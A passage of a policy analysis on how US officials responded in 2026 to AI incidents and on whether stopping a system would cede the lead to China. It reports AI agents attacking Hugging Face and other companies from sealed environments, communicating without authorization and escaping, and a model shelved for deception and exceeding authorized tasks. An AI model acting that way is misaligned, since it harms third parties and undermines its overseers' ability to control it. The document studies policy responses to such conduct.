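It works less well for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on that model, which was on public sale, had also taken part, copying some private data from Hugging Face into a public data set. OpenAI says the incident did not affect the availability of its products, so customers could keep using a model that had helped with a real attack. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department had withdrawn a model because of what it might help someone do.

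OpenAI could reasonably reply that it had removed some of the model's usual safeguards for the test. It also later found that ChatGPT's normal setup could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. But the company made this measurement itself, after the incident, and officials could not have had it on July 21.

Officials who wanted a pause could still consider other systems, because the research model was not the only one that might misbehave. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication between agents had increased during one of the training runs that produced the research model, so later models trained in the same way might also communicate without authorization. Anthropic and Meta then discovered that their own models had hacked into companies from supposedly sealed environments, according to the Center for AI Safety. Semafor reported that OpenAI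 disclosed two more security breaches hours after the White House briefed companies on its framework.

Weak rules partly caused the delay in telling them. No federal law requires companies to report on internal models or incidents involving them. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien think, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, that the attack probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, New York and Illinois. If OpenAI had been the only victim, the public might never have heard about the attack.

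#### The government had no clear power

*Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that the government had no oversight of the abilities of internal models. The June executive order provided only for voluntary tests, and export controls could not have stopped OpenAI's American staff from running the research model. Lieu's office complained that the Commerce Department had to use export law "awkwardly" in June and said the government needed clear authority.

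Weak legal footing had not stopped Commerce Secretary Lutnick from imposing controls on Anthropic by letter a few weeks earlier. He could have sent OpenAI the same kind of letter about GPT-5.6 Sol, which had foreign users just as Anthropic's models did. He could also have reimposed the controls on Anthropic after it disclosed its own rogue agents, but no one reported that he did. Officials could also have publicly asked OpenAI to pause, which requires no statute. The missing law explains why nobody ordered an internal run to stop, but not why the administration didn't use the tools it had used on Anthropic.

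If legal doubts had held officials back, they might have welcomed a new legal power. Trump spoke of looking at controls, but neither he nor Cairncross complained publicly of being unable to stop OpenAI, and Cairncross argued against any new regulation.

#### Race framing made officials unwilling

Trump's answer on July 29 is the most direct evidence for this explanation. When a reporter asked him about controls after an AI system escaped, he gave the race with China as his reason for caution. He also said China had "virtually no controls" and that whoever wins with AI is "going to win".

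But he was asked about controls in general, not about halting a particular run, and he said that "we have to be careful in both ways". By then OpenAI had said that it had paused training, so he could be cautious about new rules without leaving the research model running. His remark shows that race framing made him reluctant to regulate, but not that he would have kept a dangerous system on.

In the same answer, he gave another reason. He said of the AI companies, "I know many of these people," and that he didn't want to restrict them from doing great work. Critics in both parties thought such friendships were a bigger reason than competition with China. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, blamed "too cozy a relationship" between the companies and officials, according to The Jerusalem Post. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political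 committee that supports Trump. Both explanations apply to David Sacks, a technology investor who argues that rules would slow American companies in the race with China.

There was also no reported order against Anthropic, even though the administration already distrusted the company and Anthropic's agents had hacked three other companies. If the administration had only been protecting a donor, it would probably have treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI. This suggests that it held back for a reason that applied to both July cases, such as the harm already being over, a general dislike of regulation or the fear of losing to China.

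The contrast with June also fits the idea that fear of China makes leaders quick to stop a model that China could exploit and slow to stop a misaligned one. But the two cases differ in too many other ways to prove it.

Better evidence may exist inside the government. If someone at the Commerce Department or the White House proposed withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol or pausing OpenAI's training, and a superior refused because of China, that would strongly support the weak version of the argument. If nobody proposed it, officials may never have weighed a stop against the race. Congress had not obtained an answer by September. Casar had asked whether OpenAI had shared information about the incident with law enforcement or any government agency, and he complained that the company's reply did not name any.

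## The rejected call for a slowdown, September to December 2026

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the leading AI companies to slow down, partly because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Within three days, President Trump had called the danger a hoax, and Speaker Mike Johnson had ruled out a moratorium because it would help China. Amodei was asking for much more than a halt to one suspect system, and his critics gave other reasons besides China, so the refusal supports the argument about race framing less than it may seem to.

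### What Amodei asked for

*Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* (Puel, 2026) recalls that in January Amodei still thought slowing AI was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Amodei explains why he changed his mind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI. Developers call this recursive self-improvement, and Amodei feared that it would outrun their ability to understand and control the results.

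The other was the Hugging Face attack. It hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei thought a more capable and equally misaligned swarm of agents could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gave no probability, so nobody can compare the warning directly with a stopping threshold.

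His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help judge whether its models are aligned.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

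Anthropic immediately committed itself to the evaluators. Amodei expected the agreement between companies to need government support because some forms of it would be legally difficult. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan was milder than an industry-wide pause and did not call for switching off any particular system. He thought the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about misalignment. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could now greatly reduce the danger.

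### The condition about China

Amodei argued that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party, according to a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). If they slowed by more, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead. To protect the lead, he wanted to deny China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American models.

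This condition limits the extra time for safety work to the length of the American lead. If the United States had the 12-month lead that Vice President Vance claimed in 2025, its companies could gain at most one extra year, and China would have caught up by the end of it. A second year would require a longer lead or a slowdown in China too.

Amodei agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He feared that Chinese projects would take risks with misalignment and, if they avoided disaster, could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that Amodei never explains how a lead in AI models would turn into military dominance. Drones also need factories, minerals, energy and trained units. If Bauschard is right, falling slightly behind in models would do much less harm than Amodei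 feared, and the United States could accept a longer slowdown.

Amodei's position is a counterexample to part of the argument about race framing. He believes that losing to China would be disastrous, but he still wants to use some of the American lead for safety, much as Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested in 2024. He thinks the race limits how long a slowdown can last but doesn't rule one out.

### Support from rival companies

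On September 8, in the same week as the call, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". His post had 172 million views by the time *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) described the episode. In July, more than 1,200 AI workers had asked Washington to help build a plan for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

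Some senior people at OpenAI already agreed. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

Sam Altman replied to Amodei that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has dismissed AI risks as overblown, opposed it.

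The support was broad but came with few commitments. Altman made one firm commitment in his reply, to the evaluators, and set no date or speed limit. A company that slowed down alone would lose customers to its American rivals, so Amodei wanted them to act together. Without a government willing to help them coordinate, American companies would have this reason to hurry even if China had no AI industry.

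### Reasons for refusing

The replies from Trump, Johnson, Bessent and David Sacks expressed fear of China, disbelief in the danger and suspicion of the companies. These reasons should be considered separately, because a leader who holds only one of them might answer differently about a single suspect system.

#### Losing to China

"Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said. He told reporters during a trip to Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, Garekar reported.

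Johnson said on September 13 that people had to resist Congress "imposing some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026). His reason, which he gave two days later, was that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China, with serious consequences for national security (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

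Amodei had not proposed a moratorium, and Johnson accepted more of Amodei's plan than the headlines suggested. Johnson said companies should slow down if they wanted to, and he called for independent auditors and more transparency from developers. He expected Trump and President Xi Jinping to "make commitments to one another", though he rejected an international agency to regulate AI. He used China as an argument against a compulsory national halt but left room for milder measures.

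Four days before Amodei's essay, Bessent made the most extreme claim about the race. He said "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

#### Disbelief in the danger

On September 14 Trump phoned Huang while Huang was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience that the warnings were "a hoax" and that robots would not take over the world. He wrote on social media that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

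A leader who believes this would refuse a slowdown even without a rival. If a Chinese lead does no harm (V = 0), while the loss from a catastrophe stays at 100 and the economic cost of stopping at 1, the formula gives a stopping threshold of only 1%. A leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% would still leave the system running. A leader may refuse because disbelief lowers his estimate of the risk or because race framing raises the threshold.

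Belief in the race and doubt about the danger may also be connected, since a president who badly wants to win has a motive to doubt warnings that would slow him down. But people can believe in the race without dismissing the danger, as Amodei does. Vance took the possibility of losing control seriously when Ross Douthat asked him about it in 2025. Bessent criticized "alarmism" but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

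#### Suspicion of the companies

Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Sacks suspected the AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which established companies obtain rules that newer competitors can't afford to follow. He also said that AI companies faced enormous legal liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, so their wish to slow down was not purely altruistic.

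Sacks wrote that he supported a company's decision to be responsible and slow down if its unreleased models were frightening enough, but that it should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He was right that companies need no permission to stop their own systems, and OpenAI had paused part of its training in July and August without asking for any. But he did not address the problem of competitors continuing while one company slows down.

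Bessent also thought the companies were trying to pass on their responsibility. He said the government would not shield them from liability and could not "absolve" them (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

Some people who want more regulation were just as suspicious of Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questioned whether the industry should police itself.

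Suspicion can prevent a shutdown by making a true warning less convincing. Suppose a leader would shut down an AI system if he thought its chance of causing a catastrophe was above 6.3%, and his initial estimate is 2%. If he believes the developer is ten times as likely to warn about a dangerous system as about a safe one, a warning raises his estimate to 17% and he shuts the system down. If he thinks the developer often raises false alarms for its own benefit, and is only twice as likely to warn about a dangerous system as about a safe one, the same warning raises his estimate to just 4% and he leaves the system on.

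### Xi's visit to Washington

Xi visited Washington later in September. The United States and China did not agree to slow AI down, but the White House took steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Amodei applauded these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). On October 3, Bessent was still saying that the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*), so much of the detail was probably unsettled.

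A hotline could make an American shutdown easier to order, even though it would not commit either government to stop anything. A president who shut down a dangerous system could tell Beijing what had gone wrong and urge it to check its own systems. If China then paused too, the American lead would be safer. A hotline would also reduce the risk that one country blames the other for an attack by a rogue AI system, the mistake that players in RAND's exercises feared.

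Bessent had said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, but less than a month later he was planning a joint warning system with China. His view of the race evidently allowed some cooperation on safety.

### An accord without an off switch

On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, not only AI far beyond human ability. Trump adopted this usage in an executive order the same day, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

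The accord is voluntary and covers companies' internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

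Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Webindia123's *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (2026). A moral obligation gives officials no legal power to stop a model. If an auditor found a model misaligned, the company's board could halt it. But a government that wanted to overrule the board would have to use existing powers, such as the export controls it used on Anthropic in June.

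The audits could still help, because an outside auditor has less reason than a manager to ignore warnings like those OpenAI missed that summer. How much they help the government depends on whether officials also learn what the auditor finds.

On December 3 the White House set deadlines. The six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have common standards to check against.

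By early December Amodei had received part of what he asked for.

| What Amodei proposed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic had begun working with them, OpenAI had promised to follow, and the accord encouraged similar steps |
| Common standards and speed limits in democracies | A voluntary American accord on audits and controls, with no speed limit |
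| Coordination with China | Steps toward an incident hotline, with no agreement to slow down |

The administration was willing to accept measures that didn't slow companies down. This is consistent with its concern about China, but also with a general dislike of regulation. Huang's company signed the accord even though he thinks the risks are overblown, so signing is weak evidence that a signatory has come to believe in the danger.

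### The model OpenAI shelved

The day before the signing, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized.

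OpenAI acted without a government order. In July it had halted its agents only after they attacked another company, but this time it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, before any customer had used it. The company did not wait for proof that the model would do serious harm, and a leader would probably face similarly incomplete evidence.

The race with China did not prevent this stop, and there is no sign that the race caused it. The company had other reasons to be careful, because another public failure could have seriously harmed it. It was under investigation in Congress over the Hugging Face attack, and in mid-September it had disclosed six more examples of concerning behavior by its models, according to Shultz.

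The stop was also small, because OpenAI only delayed a release and could keep selling its existing models. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the middle of November, at most about seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra could have come out. OpenAI would give up much more by shelving a model for a year, or by shutting down one it relied on for its own research.

OpenAI's decision to stop supports Sacks's claim that companies can do so without permission. It doesn't show that every company would stop, or that OpenAI would stop again if a competitor were about to overtake it. The administration's preference for self-policing depends on both being true.

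### The election and the second essay

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and will take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the industry's campaign groups did badly while groups favoring AI safety did well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

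The new majority could pass a bill like the AI Kill Switch Act, but Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. Congress can investigate without his agreement. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects hearings and subpoenas. These might show whether officials considered stopping an OpenAI system in July.

Amodei published his second essay the same month. He proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks, undergo testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace frontier development more generally. But he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could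 not be built safely.

As a small experiment, Anthropic also announced that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the offer hopelessly inadequate. He compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop the car.

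The numbers support his complaint. Amodei had said in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and it would take 26 such waits to add up to one year. Even that comparison overstates the slowdown, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using older models during the wait. The company could have offered a longer wait without an order from Trump or an agreement with Beijing, though its American competitors could have used the time to catch up.

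### Refusing a slowdown and refusing to stop one system

The September replies are good evidence that Trump and Johnson would reject a compulsory national pause. They are much weaker evidence that either would keep a particular suspect system running, and how weak depends on the reason for the refusal.

Of the reasons for rejecting the slowdown, fear of China applies least to a shutdown. Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter implies that he considers a Chinese lead as bad as any catastrophe. With the numbers used earlier, his threshold would be 46% for a long national pause but only about 1.1% for a halt too short to affect the race, so he could refuse the pause and still order the halt. Fear of China would matter more if one system were so far ahead of the others that stopping it would stop most of the national effort, as in *AI 2027*.

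What the president said about the danger in September is more worrying for a future shutdown decision than what he said about China, because disbelief carries over to that decision much more. A president who thinks AI takeover is a hoax will start with a low estimate of the risk from any system that people bring to his attention, and he may ask for stronger evidence than the tests can provide. Making the halt shorter or cheaper would do little to persuade him.

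Suspicion of the companies applies less to warnings about particular models than to calls for industry-wide rules. Such rules might help Anthropic against smaller competitors, so it is reasonable to ask who benefits. A developer that reports a dangerous flaw in its own best model risks lost sales and lawsuits, which makes its warning more believable. A warning about a competitor's model deserves more suspicion, although Amazon's report about Fable 5 still led to a shutdown in June.

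The replies also leave open who would make the decision. Johnson and Sacks both accepted that a company might slow down by itself. That depends on the company wanting to stop, and neither of them said what the government should do if a company found a dangerous system and kept it running.

Trump's remark about needing a strong and smart president suggests otherwise, because it implies that he would decide such cases himself. In June, after officials described a specific threat from hackers, he agreed within about a day that the flaw in Fable 5 was a concern. There is no public record of officials bringing him an equally specific warning about a system that was still running and working against its own developer.

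## Whether an American stop would hand the lead to China

When Trump, Johnson and Bessent rejected a slowdown, they assumed China would use it to pull ahead. In 2026 the best Chinese models were about three to eight months behind the best American ones, depending on who measured. If every American developer stopped for six months while China continued at full speed, China could well take the lead. A national stop of one week would use up only a small part of the American lead, and so would a much longer stop of one system if other American companies kept working.

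### How far ahead American models are

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights so anyone can download and run the model. The best American models are closed. Testers often compare open models with closed ones, and the results give some idea of the gap between the two countries. They are only a rough guide because Amazon has an open-weight model and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed.

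*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best open-weight model with the first public closed model to reach the same score on an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, led with 368.

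Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated the gap for that model (CAISI 2026).

| Who measured | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight and closed models, December 2026 | 93 days |
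| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, average for 2023 to 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |

Release dates explain some of the differences. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the gap was 64 days. Twenty-nine days later it was 93 days, because nobody had released a better open-weight model. Measured this way, the gap grows by a day every day, then drops suddenly when a new model comes out.

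Analysts also disagree about how to convert scores into a time lag. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three methods: matching the trailing model with the frontier model that scores just above it, matching it with the one that scores just below it, or fitting smooth lines to the scores and comparing those. The choice makes a large difference. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponded to 8 points on its index, but the best score has risen by only about 15 points a year since 2024, a pace at which 8 points would take more than six months.

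The choice of tests may matter even more. *How far behind are open models?* used results from 17 benchmarks and found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. One likely reason is that developers can train their models on questions similar to the public ones, which makes the models look more capable than they are. If so, the shorter estimates understate how far China is behind.

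The gap is also longer in hacking, the ability that most worried American officials in June. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, matched the scores closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. A joint British and American test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), also found Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models.

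By Raschka's method, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. But some people think China has already caught up. After Moonshot released the model in July 2026, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it overturned the conventional view of a six-to-eight-month gap, and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks. Kimi K3 ranked behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were both just weeks old.

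Other reports give the gap as a percentage. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gave it as 2.7%. A percentage difference in scores, even a small one, doesn't show how long the gap would take to close.

All these figures cover only released models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real lead could be longer or shorter.

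### The gap in computing power

The American advantage in chips is much larger. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a ratio of about seven to one. Epoch AI estimates that the total power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. If China's total compute grew at that pace, China would take a little over two years to reach the current American level.

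China's own chipmakers are not closing this gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), while OpenAI's site in Abilene has the equivalent of about a million.

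China could still raise its share of the world's compute with foreign chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts that share at about 11% now and assumes about 15% by 2031. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all Chinese AI compute.

China is about two years behind the United States in compute but only months behind in models. Chinese developers must be making up the difference, perhaps by training more efficiently or by learning from American work. The 2025 Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* found no strong evidence that they trained more efficiently, and argued that advances in one country quickly spread to the other or are stolen. If advances still spread this way, an American pause would slow China as well.

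### What a stop would use up

The simplest assumption is that American models don't improve during a stop, while Chinese models improve at their usual pace. Each month of the stop then shortens the American lead by a month. The table applies this assumption to a national stop, with leads of three, four and eight months.

| Length of a national stop | 3-month lead | 4-month lead | 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
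| One week | 8% used | 6% used | 3% used |
| One month | 33% used | 25% used | 13% used |
| Six months | China leads by 3 months | China leads by 2 months | 75% used |

If all American AI development had stopped for the 18 days that Claude Fable 5 was offline, the stop would have used up about 20% of a three-month lead, or about 5% of the 12-month lead that Vance claimed in 2025.

If only one system stops, the United States loses at most the lead that the system's developer had over the next-best American company. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, the leading company's American competitors start a month behind. If they keep working, they reach its level a month after it stops, so the country ends up one month behind where it would have been, however long the leader's system stays off.

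| Length of a stop by the leading company | Most the country could lose | Share of a 4-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| One week | One week | 6% |
| One month | One month | 25% |
| Six months | One month | 25% |

If two American companies are level, stopping one of them sets the country back very little. But if one company is far ahead of the others, as in *AI 2027*, stopping it sets the country back nearly as much as a national stop would.

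### Why a stop might cost less

Chinese developers might slow down if they had no new American models to learn from, for instance through distillation. If China improved at only half its usual pace during a six-month national stop, the American lead would shrink by three months instead of six. Starting four months behind, China would overtake the United States during the stop only if it kept up more than two-thirds of its usual pace.

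Nobody knows how fast Chinese developers would advance if American developers stopped. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model from 2023 to 2025 was American. That would be expected whether Chinese developers depended on American work or worked independently with fewer chips. Even if they did depend on it, they could keep learning from existing American models during an American stop, so they might not slow down until they had nearly caught up.

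A halt to training also wouldn't stop Nvidia from making chips or builders from finishing data centers. If American compute kept doubling every nine months, developers would have about 59% more of it after a six-month stop than before, which they could use to recover some of the lost time. The construction ban that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed would remove this benefit.

If the government stopped a single developer, most of the country's AI compute would probably keep running. Epoch AI finds that the top laboratories don't use most of the world's AI compute. Other American companies could also rent the chips the stopped developer no longer needed, as long as the order covered only the suspect system and not the whole building.

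### Why a stop might cost more

Theft could wipe out the lead much faster than a pause could. If Chinese hackers stole the weights of the best American model, China could run it almost immediately. American developers normally recover from a theft by building something better, which they couldn't do during a stop. But the risk of theft also weakens the case for refusing to stop, because a lead that spies can erase in a day is worth less. A model is also harder to steal once its developer has switched it off and encrypted it, as OpenAI did with its research model in July.

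American developers would also lose more from a stop if AI is speeding up AI research, as Amodei believes. Suppose their own models help them make three months of ordinary progress every month, while Chinese developers make one. A one-month stop would shrink the American lead by one month of ordinary progress, and the Americans would also give up the three months of progress they would have made. After restarting, they would gain two months on China every month and regain their old lead in about two weeks. But if Chinese developers reached the same speed during the stop, the Americans may never recover what they lost.

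Stops can also last much longer than planned, as with the P reactor at Savannah River, which never restarted. If a one-month national stop had a one-in-four chance of lasting six months, its average length would be 2.25 months, which is more than half of a four-month lead. A president could reduce this risk by deciding in advance what investigators must establish before the system can restart.

### What China has said about losing control

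China has extensive rules on AI, although Trump said in July that it had "virtually no controls." Most of these rules were not written for misaligned systems. The 2023 rules for generative AI let regulators suspend a service in serious cases, but they apply only to services offered to the public. They do not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, much as most American rules did not cover OpenAI's research model.

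Chinese officials have also spoken about the danger. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car whose driver won't feel safe accelerating without working brakes. That April, President Xi called for early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI. In September 2025, Chinese standards officials published version 2.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is guidance rather than law, and although the national emergency plan mentions AI incidents, that doesn't show that Beijing would shut down a suspect system quickly.

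These statements make it more plausible that China would take an American warning seriously, but they don't show that it would pause because the United States had. If American officials shared evidence that a particular training method produced misaligned models, Chinese developers using the same method would have their own reason to stop. A vague announcement that an American company was pausing for safety would give them much less reason.

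Chinese state media have covered the race as well as the danger. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) celebrated a gap of around 3%, which it called the lowest on record. In Global Times, Qi argued that the American dispute over whether to slow down or reject a moratorium was not a real conflict. Chinese readers have some reason to agree, because Amodei wanted to slow American companies while denying China chips. If China's leaders see an American slowdown as a way to keep China behind, they are less likely to join it.

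### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues think China is not yet racing to superintelligence, which fits the "fast follow" strategy that Astral Codex Ten described in 2025. On this account, China accepts being one or two years behind in models while it builds up its chip industry, and tries to win by using AI in factories, robots and weapons. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits this description because it set targets for how widely people and businesses would use AI.

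Astral Codex Ten also argued that Chinese leaders can't really believe in superintelligence, or they wouldn't be so relaxed about trailing the United States. This is weaker evidence, since export controls may leave them no choice but to accept being behind. They may also have changed their minds since 2025, as Chinese models improved and American companies began to describe AI that builds better AI.

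China's aims affect how much an American stop would help it. If China mainly wants to spread AI through its economy, an American pause of a few months would help it little, because its factories would still be using the same Chinese models. But if it wants superintelligence, those months could matter a great deal. American leaders can't be sure which is true, and the more damage a pause would do if they were wrong, the more they will want to know before ordering one.

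### Would Beijing close its own data centers?

China's leaders would face the same choice if a Chinese system seemed misaligned. Being behind already could make them less willing to stop, even though they have no lead to lose. A leader who expects to lose the race, and thinks losing would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe, has little to gain from caution. If he puts the chance of an American lead at 90% if he continues and 100% if he stops, the formula used earlier gives him a stopping threshold of about 53% (with V at 90, L at 100 and E at 1).

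That leader would have to fear American AI dominance very much. If he thought an American lead was only half as bad as a catastrophe, his threshold would be about 11%. Evidence that China's leaders are not racing to superintelligence suggests the lower number is closer to the truth, though nobody outside the leadership can be certain.

China has closed computing facilities before. In 2021 it banned cryptocurrency mining, in which it had led the world, and much of the business moved to the United States. The ban is better evidence that China can close data centers than that it would close strategic ones, because Beijing worried about mining's financial risk and energy use and didn't consider it essential to national power. A Chinese AI company would also find it much harder than an American one to fight a shutdown order in court.

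The Chinese government's larger problem may be learning of the danger in time. Managers at the Savannah River nuclear weapons plant kept accident reports from officials in Washington, and Chinese managers who have promised to catch up with the United States could have a similar reason to keep quiet.

Open-weight models present another difficulty, because a stop is only effective before the company publishes the weights. Beijing could order Moonshot to stop running Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it couldn't recall the copies that people around the world have already downloaded.

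### What the lead is worth

Ó hÉigeartaigh and others think American leaders are afraid of losing a race that China hasn't entered. The two countries' models are close in capability, but that doesn't settle whether China is racing, since two countries can be close in a technology without either one rushing to build superintelligence. It does weaken any claim that China can't compete. A pause may be unsafe when China is three months behind, even if it was safe when China was a year behind.

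Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead implies that keeping the lead is worth almost any sacrifice. The best argument for this view is that a few months could be decisive once AI speeds up its own development. But a government that believed this would also have to protect the lead from other threats, and chip sales to China are a much larger threat than a shutdown. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

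Astral Codex Ten made a similar comparison with safety rules. It estimated that the rules under discussion in 2025 would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model, reducing a tenfold American compute advantage to about 9.8-fold. Selling China advanced chips could reduce it to about twofold. These estimates are rough, and they cover testing and disclosure rules rather than a shutdown. Even so, some people who oppose safety rules because of China also support selling it chips, which suggests that the lead is not always their main concern.

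### A slowdown that both sides can check

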